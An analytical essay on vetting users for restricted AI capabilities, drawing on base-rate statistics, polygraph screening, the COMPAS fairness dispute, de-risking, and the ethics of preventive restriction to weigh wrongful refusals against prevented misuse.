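The suspicious threshold flags about 200 loyal employees for every spy it catches. The friendly threshold flags about 20 per spy caught and classifies over 99.5% of people correctly, but it misses eight of the ten spies. Moving from the friendly threshold to the suspicious one catches six more spies and flags 1,559 more loyal employees, or about 260 for each extra spy. If everyone who failed the test were dismissed, the suspicious threshold would be better only if catching one more spy justified dismissing about 260 more loyal employees.

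The panel found this choice unacceptable and concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for agencies to rely on when screening employees. It would not have objected in the same way to testing criminal suspects, half of whom might be guilty. A test produces about 1,000 times as many false accusations for each correct one when one person in 1,000 is guilty as when one in two is. The base rate mattered much more than the threshold or the accuracy of the test.

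Agencies seem to have chosen lenient thresholds. The Defense Department reported 8,784 counterintelligence examinations, of which only 290, or about 3%, produced a significant response or substantive information. National Research Council members worried less about those 290 people than about many officials' belief that passing the test cleared everyone else of suspicion. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for years, would probably have passed repeatedly. AI providers could make the same mistake by relaxing their monitoring of users who pass vetting.

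The panel wanted a failed polygraph test to lead only to further investigation, if agencies used the polygraph at all. Doctors similarly follow a cheap screening test with a more accurate one. Suppose the provider in the example gives its 10,007 flagged applicants a second check that clears 90% of the harmless ones and still catches six of the eight misusers. Wrongful refusals fall from 9,999 to about 1,000, or roughly 170 for each misuse prevented. At an hour per applicant, the second check would occupy five or six full-time reviewers for a year.

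That gain depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. If both checks penalize people for having no employer, the second will mostly confirm the first's mistakes. The panel also pointed out that there was no follow-up test more accurate than the polygraph. AI providers have a more accurate check for doubts about facts, such as calling a client, but not for doubts about intentions.

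The panel also advised against settling polygraph policy by a numerical cost-benefit analysis, because the inputs were too uncertain and there was no scientific way to put staff morale and the chance of catching a spy on one scale. The same objection applies to R, which combines a lost research project and a possible death in a single number. But a provider that refuses flagged applicants has made that comparison even if it never writes the number down. In the example, it acts as if preventing one misuse mattered more than avoiding 1,250 wrongful refusals. Stating this lets other people object to it, which fits the panel's view that analysts should set out the likely outcomes and leave the value judgement to accountable decision-makers.

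The Department of Energy later reduced the number of employees it screened from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people reduces the number of false accusations, but it does not make each accusation more likely to be true unless spies are more common in the smaller group.

### What is known about the base rate

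The invented example assumes that one applicant in 10,000 would misuse access, and at that rate vetting is the best policy for an R of 10,000. If the true rate were one in 1,000, vetting would be best only for an R between about 125 and 4,500. An R of 10,000 is above that range, so the provider should approve nobody. If the rate were one in 100,000, the range would be 12,500 to 450,000, and the provider should approve everyone because 10,000 is below it. A provider therefore needs to know the base rate at least roughly, but the published data do not show it.

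The most detailed figures come from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These figures cannot be used to calculate the share of security users who are malicious. They leave out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to classify the attackers' techniques, and they do not count accounts doing legitimate security work. About two-thirds of the 832 accounts used Claude to develop malware, which approved penetration testers may also do.

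The number of accounts caught also depends on how much effort the provider puts into detection. If 100 people misuse a model and the detection rate rises from 20% to 60%, the number caught triples even though misuse hasn't changed. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second, and acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the rise.

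The totals for all bans are much larger and even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, compared with 1.45 million in the previous six months. These totals cover every kind of policy violation, including use from unsupported countries, and they rise with the number of users and the strictness of enforcement, so would-be attackers almost certainly did not become eight times as common. The totals also include mistaken bans, 42,000 of which Anthropic reversed on appeal.

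Accounts also don't correspond one-to-one with people. Anthropic's September misuse report links nine accounts to a group in Russia that was building software for attack drones, but the group used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. In another case, an attacker spent about three weeks using an access key stolen from a legitimate customer. Even careful vetting of that customer would not have revealed the risk.

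Anthropic also warns that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable ones it found between December 2025 and August 2026. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that five of them are biological. Some of these may not have been attempts to cause harm. One scientist wanted help with a grant application for experiments on the chikungunya virus, work that can contribute to a vaccine or produce a more dangerous virus. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that the company was unsure of the researchers' aims, though they had evaded its regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. A provider can't count misusers exactly if it can't tell whether someone it has investigated is one.

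All these figures describe people who used Claude, most of whom never applied for restricted capabilities. Applicants could be more dangerous on average, because the capabilities attract attackers, or less dangerous, because attackers avoid identity checks. The base rate may also differ between groups of applicants. The most useful figure would be the share of vetted users who misused their access, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published it.

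### What a clean record proves

Anthropic's September report, which comes closest to such a figure, found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or the restricted Mythos models. This is encouraging, but finding no misuse is weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose a provider has approved n users and each has a probability p of misusing access. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

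(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n people have done something with no bad outcomes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in n, with 95% confidence.

If a provider had approved 3,000 users and none had misused access, the true rate of misuse could still be about 1 in 1,000, ten times the base rate in the invented example. In a group the size of Project Glasswing, which has about 200 organisations, the true rate could be 1 in 67 even if no organisation had misused access.

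These limits assume that the provider would have noticed every misuse. If it notices only half, the limit for 3,000 users doubles to 1 in 500. Users also need time to misbehave, so a clean record among people approved last week is little evidence of what they will do over the next year. Because the provider has already refused the applicants it found most suspicious, the misuse rate among approved users is probably lower than the base rate among all applicants.

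A provider would need to find no misuse among about 135,000 approved users to show with 95% confidence that the misuse rate is no higher than 1 in 45,000, the rate the example's vetting achieves. The example's scheme approves only 89,993 people, including two misusers. Providers could assemble a larger sample by pooling their records and publishing, for each access level, how many users they had approved, how long those users had had access and how many they had removed for misuse. For the highest levels, which admit only a few specialist teams, even pooled records would cover too few users to rule out a dangerous rate of misuse.

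## Comparing wrongful refusals between groups of applicants

A scheme's overall false positive rate can hide large differences between groups. A vetting process that refuses 10% of harmless applicants overall may refuse 5% of those who work for large companies and 40% of those who work alone. Most of the research on such differences grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, the commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending.

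### The COMPAS dispute

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (May 2016), by the investigative news organisation ProPublica, compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrests. ProPublica got the scores through a public records request and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated anyone who scored above 4 (medium or high risk) as flagged. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

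| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Flagged, of those not arrested again (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Not flagged, of those arrested again (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Arrested again, of those flagged (PPV) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

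Black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged as higher risk. White defendants who were arrested again were much more likely than Black ones to have been rated low risk. ProPublica concluded that the risk score was biased against Black defendants.

Northpointe (now Equivant), which made COMPAS, replied that a flag meant about the same for both groups, since roughly 60% of flagged defendants in each were arrested again. It argued that an unbiased score naturally produces unequal error rates when groups have different levels of risk. ProPublica accepted that this explained part of the gap but answered that the situation looked different to a defendant wrongly classed as a future criminal. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that the same score could be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's.

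ProPublica and Northpointe counted the same mistakes but divided them by different totals. ProPublica divided the 805 wrongly flagged Black defendants by the 1,795 Black defendants who were not arrested again, which gives 45%. Northpointe's measure divides them by the 2,174 Black defendants who were flagged, which gives 37%, slightly less than the 41% for white defendants.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified an error in ProPublica's data. ProPublica had dropped people it could not follow for two years if they had not been arrested again, but kept those who had. This left 998 too many reoffenders in the data and raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. Correcting the error lowers the PPVs, but ProPublica's main finding still holds because the false positive rates are calculated only from people who were not arrested again and so do not change.

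### Why both kinds of fairness cannot hold at once

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides were asking for things that no imperfect tool could deliver together when base rates differ. Chouldechova's proof rests on an identity that holds for any process that flags some people and not others:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate and p is the base rate, so p/(1 − p) is the number of people who will cause harm for each person who won't. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of harmful people the process misses, so 1 − FNR is the share it flags, or its sensitivity. The middle term, (1 − PPV)/PPV, is the number of wrong flags for each correct one. Multiplying the first and last terms gives the number of correct flags per harmless person. Multiplying that by the middle term gives the number of wrong flags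 per harmless person, which is the false positive rate.

Suppose half the people in one group and a quarter of those in another will cause harm. In both groups, a tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 60% and a false negative rate of 30%.

- In the first group, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.7, or 47%.
- In the second, it is 0.333 × 0.667 × 0.7, or 16%.

To bring these two rates together, the designers have to let the PPVs or the false negative rates differ. Chouldechova calculated that for COMPAS to give Black defendants the same false positive rate as white defendants while keeping the PPVs equal, the score would have had to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended, instead of 28%.

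Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) for scores that give each person a probability of being harmful. They considered three conditions. The scores are calibrated in each group, meaning that predicted risks match actual rates of harm. Harmful people have the same average score in both groups, and so do harmless people. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates of harm or the outcome can be predicted perfectly.

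The reason takes only a little algebra. A calibrated score has an average in each group equal to that group's base rate, p. Let x be the average score of harmful people and y the average score of harmless people, and suppose that each is the same in both groups. Then

p = px + (1 − p)y, which gives y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p)

If p differs between the groups, the same x and y can satisfy this equation in both groups only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means the score is never wrong. This result applies to any score, whether software or human reviewers produce it.

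Equal refusal rates don't solve the problem either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that when base rates differ between groups, a useful but imperfect score can have at most one of three properties: the same distribution of scores in both groups, the same error rates in both, or the same meaning for each score in both.

### The same conflict when misuse is rare

Nobody knows whether the base rate of misuse differs between groups of applicants, but a tiny difference would produce the conflict. Suppose two groups of 100,000 people apply. In group A, 2 in 10,000 would misuse access, and in group B, 1 in 10,000 would. In both groups, 0.08% of the applicants whom vetting flags would misuse access (the PPV), and vetting misses 20% of those who would (the false negative rate).

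| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would misuse access | 20 | 10 |
| Misusers refused | 16 | 8 |
| Harmless people refused | 19,984 | 9,992 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 10% |

Group A has ten more misusers and about 10,000 more wrongful refusals. Those extra refusals achieve very little. With equal PPVs, 99.92% of the people refused in each group are harmless. If the vetting instead refused 10% of harmless people in both groups and still caught 80% of misusers, 99.84% of those refused in group A would be harmless. No applicant or reviewer would notice that difference, and about 10,000 more people in group A would get access.

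In court, a flag that meant a 60% risk for one group and a 30% risk for another would seriously mislead a judge. When misuse is rare, a provider loses much less by giving up equal positive predictive values (the share of flagged applicants who would misuse the capability), so equal error rates are the better target. But the provider can't measure those rates directly, because it doesn't learn which refused applicants were harmless.

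### Measured base rates depend on where people look

Tests of COMPAS compared its predictions with arrests, but many crimes never lead to an arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch a larger share of offenders in one group, that group will appear to reoffend more. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffending. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) finds reason to think that the chance that a lower-level offence leads to arrest differs between racial groups. Such offences make up most arrests.

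An AI provider could create the same distortion. Suppose two groups of users each contain ten misusers per 100,000, but investigators examine the first group more closely and catch eight of its ten, compared with four in the second. The first group will appear to have twice the rate of misuse. If the provider used those rates in its vetting and kept PPV and sensitivity equal across the groups, the first group would have about twice the rate of wrongful refusals, solely because investigators had examined it more closely.

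The distortion can also sustain itself. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) models software that sends police wherever they have recorded the most crime. Officers find more crime where they patrol, so the software keeps sending them back, regardless of the true crime rate. Including crimes reported by the public weakened this loop but did not remove it. A provider could limit the problem by reviewing a random sample of accounts from every group with equal care and estimating misuse rates from that sample, though the sample would have to be very large because misuse is rare.

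### Credential rules and risk scores

A scheme can refuse applicants because they lack a required credential or because it predicts that they are dangerous. Both can produce unequal refusals between groups, but the impossibility results explain only some of the inequality that comes from prediction. Suppose a provider requires applicants to have an employer, and people with and without one are equally likely to misuse access. The rule still refuses every harmless applicant without an employer, so the false positive rate for that group is 100%. The provider could reduce it by accepting other evidence.

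If a rule requires a firm to have two certified testers, applicants can see what they lack and outsiders can work out whom the rule excludes. But a risk score can penalise the same people without anyone noticing, for example by giving weight to a company email address. Differences between groups can also remain after adjusting for obvious factors. Chouldechova found that among Broward County defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged as high risk were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and 1.7 times as high after accounting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

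### Whom the published rules exclude or limit

People without an organisation face the clearest limit, since Anthropic caps them at Defense Access however skilled they are. This limit is fairly new. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) describes an independent German researcher's application in September, when the programme had a single level. The evidence included public profiles and a personal blog dating back to 2003. The portal listed basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounties as uses of the programme. Since October, penetration testing and red teaming have fallen under Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals.

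Small firms can apply for that level, but the fixed requirements burden them more. Every firm must attest that it has company-controlled devices, restrictions on outbound network traffic, phishing-resistant login methods, and background checks. Anthropic also asks firms without an accreditation or similar proof to have two certified testers. A consultant who works alone can't meet that requirement, but could submit a recent CVE credit in the firm's name instead.

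Applicants' location and income also affect whether they can get approval. OpenAI does not offer its cybersecurity scheme, now called Daybreak, in every region, and people outside the supported regions cannot get approval however good their evidence is. Individuals must also be at least 18 and have a paid plan and a physical security key of an approved type. There is good reason to require the key, because it protects approved accounts from thieves, but its price is a larger share of income in a poorer country. Anthropic requires a physical photo ID, which excludes anyone without one.

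For nationals of distrusted states, the rules are less clear. Anthropic's entry requirements do not mention nationality, and OpenAI does not disclose the checks behind a refusal, so a refused applicant cannot tell whether nationality played a part. Governments can also restrict access. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), the Trump administration moved in June to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reportedly because of concerns about Chinese access to Mythos and a call from Amazon's chief executive. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the administration to reverse the move.

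Nationality is a poor way to find the people such restrictions are meant to stop. Even if one applicant in 1,000 from a country worked for a hostile agency, refusing them all would turn away 999 harmless people for each agent. The agent could also apply through a front company or pay a citizen of another country to apply, options an ordinary researcher usually doesn't have.

### What applicants report

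Some applicants have described their refusals on OpenAI's public forum. In Alenezi's thread, *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a certified bug bounty hunter in Saudi Arabia reports about ten failed attempts with a national ID and a passport. In the same thread, a South Korean applicant describes more than 100 failed attempts to photograph a national ID. The system then blocked the account before the document check, so a newly obtained passport did not help. OpenAI lists both countries as supported.

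These reports are consistent with the idea that document checks work less well for some countries' IDs, but they don't establish that. Another user in the thread had trouble on Windows and Android and then succeeded on an iPhone or iPad. Well-connected applicants fail too. *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* describes its writer's failure to get individual access from OpenAI, despite working in security for a very large company and having been approved immediately by Anthropic. A colleague on the same team was approved after trying several devices.

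OpenAI has also acknowledged that a technical fault on its side removed some individual users' access. They then had to reapply under the current requirements. One reports in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that the new check found them ineligible after more than a month of approved use. These people were not necessarily judged dangerous.

People who are approved without difficulty rarely post about it on forums, so complaints cannot show how common refusals are or whether they affect some groups more than others. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published refusal rates, either overall or by group. In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* acknowledged that the company expected to decline some eligible applications by mistake, but gave no number.

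### Dropping whole classes of customer

A company that has to answer for its customers' crimes may turn away a whole class of customers instead of judging each one. Some banks, for example, close the accounts of money-transfer firms, charities working in war zones or small banks in poorer countries. This practice, called de-risking, can make commercial sense even when nearly everyone in the class is honest, because the bank would pay for the extra checks and any fine, while the customers bear most of the harm from losing their accounts.

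A firm can also refuse a customer by not replying, which leaves the customer with no decision to challenge. In the Global Shell Games experiment, this was mostly how firms showed caution towards the customer with the terrorism profile.

AI providers have a similar incentive. Suppose it would cost $30,000 to make a verification system accept one country's identity cards, and the provider expects 20 applicants from there, each worth $1,000 in profit. Leaving the country out saves the provider $10,000. But the provider doesn't count what those 20 people might have done with access, such as finding flaws in local hospitals' software that nobody else is examining. Some may turn to open-weight models, where the provider cannot monitor them.

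Some regional limits exist for reasons other than de-risking. A provider may be unable to verify documents from a country reliably, or the law may forbid it to serve customers there. If providers published the reason for each excluded region, outsiders could tell which limits are de-risking.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest way to fix a credential rule that excludes legitimate applicants is to accept other evidence of the same fact. A long public record of security work, like van de Meer's, takes years to build, and anyone can check it. But reading a blog takes reviewers longer than looking up an accreditation, and a patient impostor can build a record too. Carter and Butchello make equitable access one of the two central principles of their framework for biological AI tools, and want the criteria to work for legitimate researchers in diverse circumstances. They also recommend that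 funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who host their tools under managed access, because hosting allows looser entry criteria.

Another partial remedy is a lower access level open to individuals, such as Defense Access, which covers much of what an independent researcher needs. This still disadvantages individuals who do authorised offensive work, but letting them earn a higher level through a period of well-behaved use could reduce the disadvantage.

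Vouching can help people whose documents are unusual. Bug bounty platforms are well placed to vouch because they have records of which researchers reported genuine flaws and stayed within the permitted targets. But vouching favours people with contacts, and a newcomer in a country with no such platform may have nobody to ask. If a provider also punishes careless vouching, sponsors may protect themselves by refusing strangers, which would recreate de-risking among sponsors.

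When software cannot read a document, a person should review it. If 2,000 applicants failed the automated check for technical reasons and each took half an hour to review, the work would take one person about seven months, which is a small expense for a large AI company. But reviewers have their own prejudices, so the provider should ask them a narrow question, such as whether the document is genuine, and not ask for a general impression of the applicant.

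A provider using risk scores could set a separate cut-off for each group. In the earlier example, suppose relaxing group A's cut-off lowered the false positive rate from 20% to 10% and sensitivity from 80% to 70%. The provider would wrongly refuse about 10,000 fewer people and approve two more misusers. Considering only these errors, the change is worthwhile if preventing one misuse justifies fewer than about 5,000 wrongful refusals.

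*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives the main argument against separate cut-offs for different groups. When risk is distributed differently across groups, a single cut-off will normally produce unequal error rates, so unequal rates are poor evidence of discrimination. Equalising them means approving one applicant and refusing another with the same estimated risk because they belong to different groups. This objection is strong when the risk estimates are good, but much weaker for AI access, where the estimates are very rough and may reflect closer surveillance of some groups.

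*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) describes another way to remove the conflict. If people change their behaviour in response to penalties and rewards, an institution can adjust these until both groups have the same base rate. But this may require different consequences for the same decision, such as a longer ban for one group than for another. Penalties and rewards would also do little to influence an attacker whom a foreign government protects.

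Publishing refusal rates by group would take little work, because providers already know applicants' countries and whether they applied alone or for an organisation. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the four-fifths rule from American employment law. If a protected group's selection rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's, that is evidence of adverse impact. The rule can miss a large gap in wrongful refusals when most people are approved. In the example with equal PPVs, the scheme approves about 80% of group A and 90% of group B. The ratio is 89%, which passes, although the scheme refuses harmless people in group A twice as often as those in group B. Providers should therefore publish refusal rates as well as approval rates, with separate figures for refusals based on missing credentials, failed document checks and judgements of risk.

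A provider can use paired test applications to check whether its reviewers treat similar people alike. Refusal rates alone don't show this, since one group may send in weaker applications. For example, the provider could give reviewers 100 pairs of invented applications that are identical except that one names Kenya and the other Canada. If reviewers approved 90 of the Canadian versions and 70 of the Kenyan ones, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and the provider would have found unequal treatment without needing to know who would misuse access.

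## Justifying a refusal to someone who has done nothing wrong

Even a scheme with the same error rate in every group would refuse some people who have done nothing wrong and never would. Lawyers and philosophers have long debated preventive measures, which restrict people for what they might do. Most of that debate concerns prisoners whom the authorities consider too dangerous to release. Refusing an applicant because of predicted misuse is also a preventive measure, unlike refusing one for a missing document, which involves no prediction about the person.

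### The presumption of harmlessness

In 1981 Jean Floud and Warren Young, writing about dangerous offenders, described a citizen's "right to be presumed free of harmful intentions". This presumption covers future acts as well as past ones, while the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial covers a particular past act, such as a burglary.

Duff (2013), in *Who Must Presume Whom to Be Innocent of What?*, cites their phrase and bases a similar presumption on the trust that citizens owe each other. If someone asks a stranger for directions and the stranger pulls out a weapon, this is insulting because nothing in the asker's behaviour called for it. Duff thinks people are entitled to this modest trust until their own conduct shows it is unwarranted.

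*Punitive and preventive justice in an era of profiling, smart prediction* (Beyleveld and Brownsword, 2019) quotes the legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner on the duties of the state. They argue that the state must protect people from harm, but must also treat them as responsible agents and use coercion only as a last resort. These duties conflict because preventing a harm may mean acting before there is reasonable suspicion, sometimes against innocent people. Ashworth and Zedner do not rule out preventive detention, but they would reserve it for people who have lost the presumption by committing a serious violent crime.

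The presumption allows some precautions. Duff accepts burglar alarms, which hinder only people who try to break in, and airport security, which burdens every passenger alike. Precautions aimed at suspicious groups are harder to justify, and Duff thinks it isn't enough that their members are more likely to be dangerous.

By this standard, much of a trusted-access scheme is unobjectionable. A safety classifier that blocks an attack on a live target works like a burglar alarm, and requiring photo ID from every applicant is like airport security. The presumption counts against using a risk score to reject some applicants because of their age or nationality.

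### Treating a responsible agent as a hazard

Adults who understand the reasons against a crime can decide not to commit it. An authority that restricts them because of a prediction acts as if they had already decided to commit it, and so denies them the chance to choose well. Critics of preventive detention say this treats a person like a dangerous animal.

Duff makes a related point about bail. A court that releases a defendant on conditions still trusts them to keep those conditions, but a court that detains them withdraws its trust completely. Duff wants bail conditions to depend on the charge, not on the court's estimate of the defendant's risk, so that the court singles nobody out. Courts may sometimes have to detain a very dangerous defendant before trial, but Duff thinks this infringes the defendant's rights and that the state owes them compensation.

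In *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?*, Douglas asks what is disrespectful about acting on a prediction. Ignoring people's ability to reason can't be enough to make it disrespectful, because putting a barrier down the middle of a motorway does that to drivers without insulting them. Predicting wrongdoing doesn't seem to be enough either. If the very rich evaded tax more often than other people, and the tax authority therefore watched them more closely, it would be predicting wrongdoing, but Douglas doubts that it would be disrespecting anyone.

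Douglas objects more to predictions that exaggerate a person's moral failings or rely on things they aren't responsible for, such as age and sex. A provider that marks applicants down for being young men makes the second kind of prediction. Predictions based on past conduct or declared plans can avoid both faults, as when a provider refuses someone because they tried to get a public model to attack a hospital.

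Beyleveld and Brownsword compare two innocent people. A court convicts John Doe of a crime he did not commit, and the state stops Richard Roe from committing a crime he would never have committed. The wrong to Doe seems clearer, partly because a conviction brings public blame. But they argue that the basic wrong is the same, since in both cases the state has stopped presuming that the person respects other people's rights. In Roe's case, the state relies on a statistical profile instead of criminal conduct.

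Beyleveld and Brownsword argue that Roe can meaningfully be called a false positive even though there is no event to check the prediction against, because courts don't have direct access to the truth about Doe either. Both decisions rest on evidence, and new evidence can overturn both.

Floud drew a distinction that would make such mistakes much harder to establish. According to *Dangerousness Debate After Floud Report*, one kind of false positive is a person whom the authorities judge dangerous but who would not reoffend. On another understanding, a sound judgement of dangerousness can justify detention even if the person would not have reoffended. An AI provider that adopted the second standard could defend any refusal by saying its assessment was reasonable, even if the applicant turned out to be harmless.

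### What quarantine shows

Health authorities quarantine people who may carry an infectious disease, although most of them have done nothing wrong. Douglas uses this practice to challenge people who accept quarantine but consider preventive detention worse in every case. Both protect others by confining people who do not deserve it. A prisoner detained after completing a sentence has already served whatever time the crime deserved.

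Critics might answer that preventive detention protects fewer people, carries more stigma, deepens inequality or makes its own predictions come true. Douglas replies that quarantine can have the same faults. It can confine people who are unlikely to be infected, and can infect them by housing them with people who have the disease. These faults may still be more common in preventive detention, so Douglas concludes only that detention is not always worse than quarantine.

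Quarantine shows that people can be restricted even when they have done nothing wrong. It gives less support to restrictions based on what someone might choose to do, because an infected person can spread a disease without deciding to. Quarantine can also end when a test comes back negative or the incubation period has passed. A refused applicant has no comparable way to be cleared, so providers have a reason to set an expiry date for refusals based on risk.

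*Dangerousness Debate After Floud Report* presents a rights-based reply, drawn from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, that only a competing right can defeat an individual's right. A detained offender is certain to lose freedom, while the public only might lose safety, so the offender's right should prevail. This argument is persuasive for one prisoner with a 5% risk of causing serious harm, but less persuasive for 1,000 such prisoners. Releasing them all would almost certainly lead to dozens of serious harms, even though nobody could predict who would cause them.

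### Losing the presumption through past conduct

Walen (2011), in *A Punitive Precondition for Preventive Detention*, argues that people can forfeit the presumption that they will obey the law as part of their punishment, just as they can forfeit their liberty. This applies only to people convicted of a very serious crime or a string of serious crimes, and Walen would limit how long the loss lasts. During that period, the state may detain them to prevent further crimes, even after their ordinary prison term has ended.

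Forfeiture can justify a provider's refusal of someone recently convicted of hacking and extortion, but not of an ordinary applicant with no such record. It also depends on a reliable finding of guilt, and a provider's own ban is weaker evidence than a conviction. Anthropic has reversed many bans on appeal, so a past ban should not count as proof of misconduct.

### Statistics about other people

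Another objection is that group statistics are not evidence about the individual. If one hobbyist in 1,000 misuses access, that figure describes hobbyists as a group, and any one of them can fairly complain of being judged by what others did.

The usual reply is that all evidence about people is partly statistical. A good reference reassures a reviewer only because people with good references usually behave well. A fingerprint match is convincing because two people hardly ever have matching prints. Douglas also points out that objections to statistical generalisation count equally against quarantine, which confines people because others with similar exposure fell ill.

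The reply is sound, but it doesn't make all statistical evidence equally good. A fingerprint can make guilt nearly certain, whereas each flagged applicant in the earlier example of 100,000 people had only a 0.08% chance of being a misuser. People can also control some kinds of evidence, such as whether they have asked a model to break into a hospital, but not others, such as their age.

More severe decisions may require more evidence about the individual. According to the American Constitution Society (2014), US law requires an individual assessment to confine someone as dangerous, but the Supreme Court has allowed lesser burdens without one, such as requiring sex offenders to register.

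Whether it is fair to act on a prediction also depends on the purpose of the decision. Castro and colleagues consider several theories of punishment and argue that the likelihood of reoffending does not justify a longer sentence. They still think predictions have an important role in allocating scarce supervision. A provider could similarly use a risk score to decide whose activity to review first, which is easier to defend than using it to refuse people.

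### Harcourt's case against prediction

Harcourt argues in *Against Prediction* that prediction can increase the harm it is meant to prevent. The book is about actuarial methods, which use statistics on groups to decide whom the police search or how long a prisoner serves. When the police search one group more, its members have a stronger reason to avoid crime, but everyone else has a weaker one. Whether crime rises or falls overall depends on how strongly each group responds.

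The same could happen with access. Suppose reviewers check hobbyists and company employees equally closely, and 30 would-be misusers apply as hobbyists and 20 as employees. The provider then concentrates its checks on hobbyists. If three of the 30 give up and eight more people apply as employees, the number of attempts rises from 50 to 55. If eight give up and only three more people apply as employees, it falls to 45.

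Harcourt acknowledges that the American data on highway searches do not measure these responses, so the argument shows that profiling can backfire, not how often it does. Lewis, writing about risk-based sentencing, considers the argument inconclusive. It is also weaker for access than for policing, because a refusal stops a misuser from getting the capability even if it deters nobody. But misusers can still join the group the provider trusts, for example by setting up a front company.

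Harcourt also warns of a ratchet effect, in which a profiled group makes up a growing share of the people caught, and this makes the profiling look justified. The feedback loop in predictive policing is similar.

Harcourt's most philosophical objection is that prediction distorts people's sense of justice. Sociologists and psychologists developed the prediction tools without a theory of just punishment, and Harcourt thinks that courts then came to favour whatever theory suited the tools. A similar distortion is plausible at an AI company, though hard to test for. Reviewers who see risk scores every day may start to treat a low score as a sign that someone deserves access, although it only estimates what that person might do.

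Harcourt proposes selecting people at random instead, which singles nobody out. Random selection would suit audits of approved accounts, but it finds few misusers when misuse is rare. If 10 of 100,000 applicants would misuse access, interviewing 5,000 applicants at random would reach an average of 0.5 misusers.

Without statistical scores, providers would rely on reviewers' impressions, which are also predictions. *Against Prevention?* (Sapir, 2008), a response to Harcourt, discusses both clinical predictions, which rest on professional judgment, and actuarial ones, which rest on statistics. It also discusses the faults of incapacitation (confining people so that they cannot offend).

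### One risk score, three decisions

Whether these objections apply to AI access depends on how similar a refusal is to detention. Consider 1,000 people whose risk score gives each a 5% chance of causing serious harm. About 50 will cause it and 950 will not. An official could use this score to detain prisoners for a year beyond their sentences or to refuse gun licences, and a provider could use it to refuse help with writing exploits. Each policy would restrict about 950 people who would not have caused serious harm, but the consequences would be very different.

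| | Extra year in prison | No gun licence | No access to an AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a harmless person loses | Home, work and family life for a year | Hunting, sport shooting or a means of protection | Help with certain tasks, and for some professionals part of their income |
| What they were entitled to | Freedom at the end of the sentence | In many countries, only a fair chance to qualify | No general right, but a stronger claim if they already had access |
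| What they can still do | Very little outside the prison | Nearly everything else | Use the public model, another provider or an open-weight model |
| Who else loses from a wrongful refusal | Their family | Usually few people | Clients, and users of software they would have made safer |
| Who suffers from a wrongful approval | Victims of a new crime | People who are shot | Possibly a great many strangers |

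Together, the 950 harmless prisoners lose 950 years of freedom to detention, or 19 years for each harm prevented. Most people refused an AI capability lose far less. But a wrongful refusal has wider effects in AI than in the other two cases, because the public also loses the repairs the person would have made.

Duff's treatment of licences fits AI access better than the arguments about prison. Driving, practising medicine and owning a gun can all endanger other people, and they require competence and special care. None is essential to ordinary civic life, so Duff thinks people may have to prove their suitability beforehand and can lose a licence more easily than their general standing as trustworthy citizens. Writing exploits and redesigning viruses have the same features.

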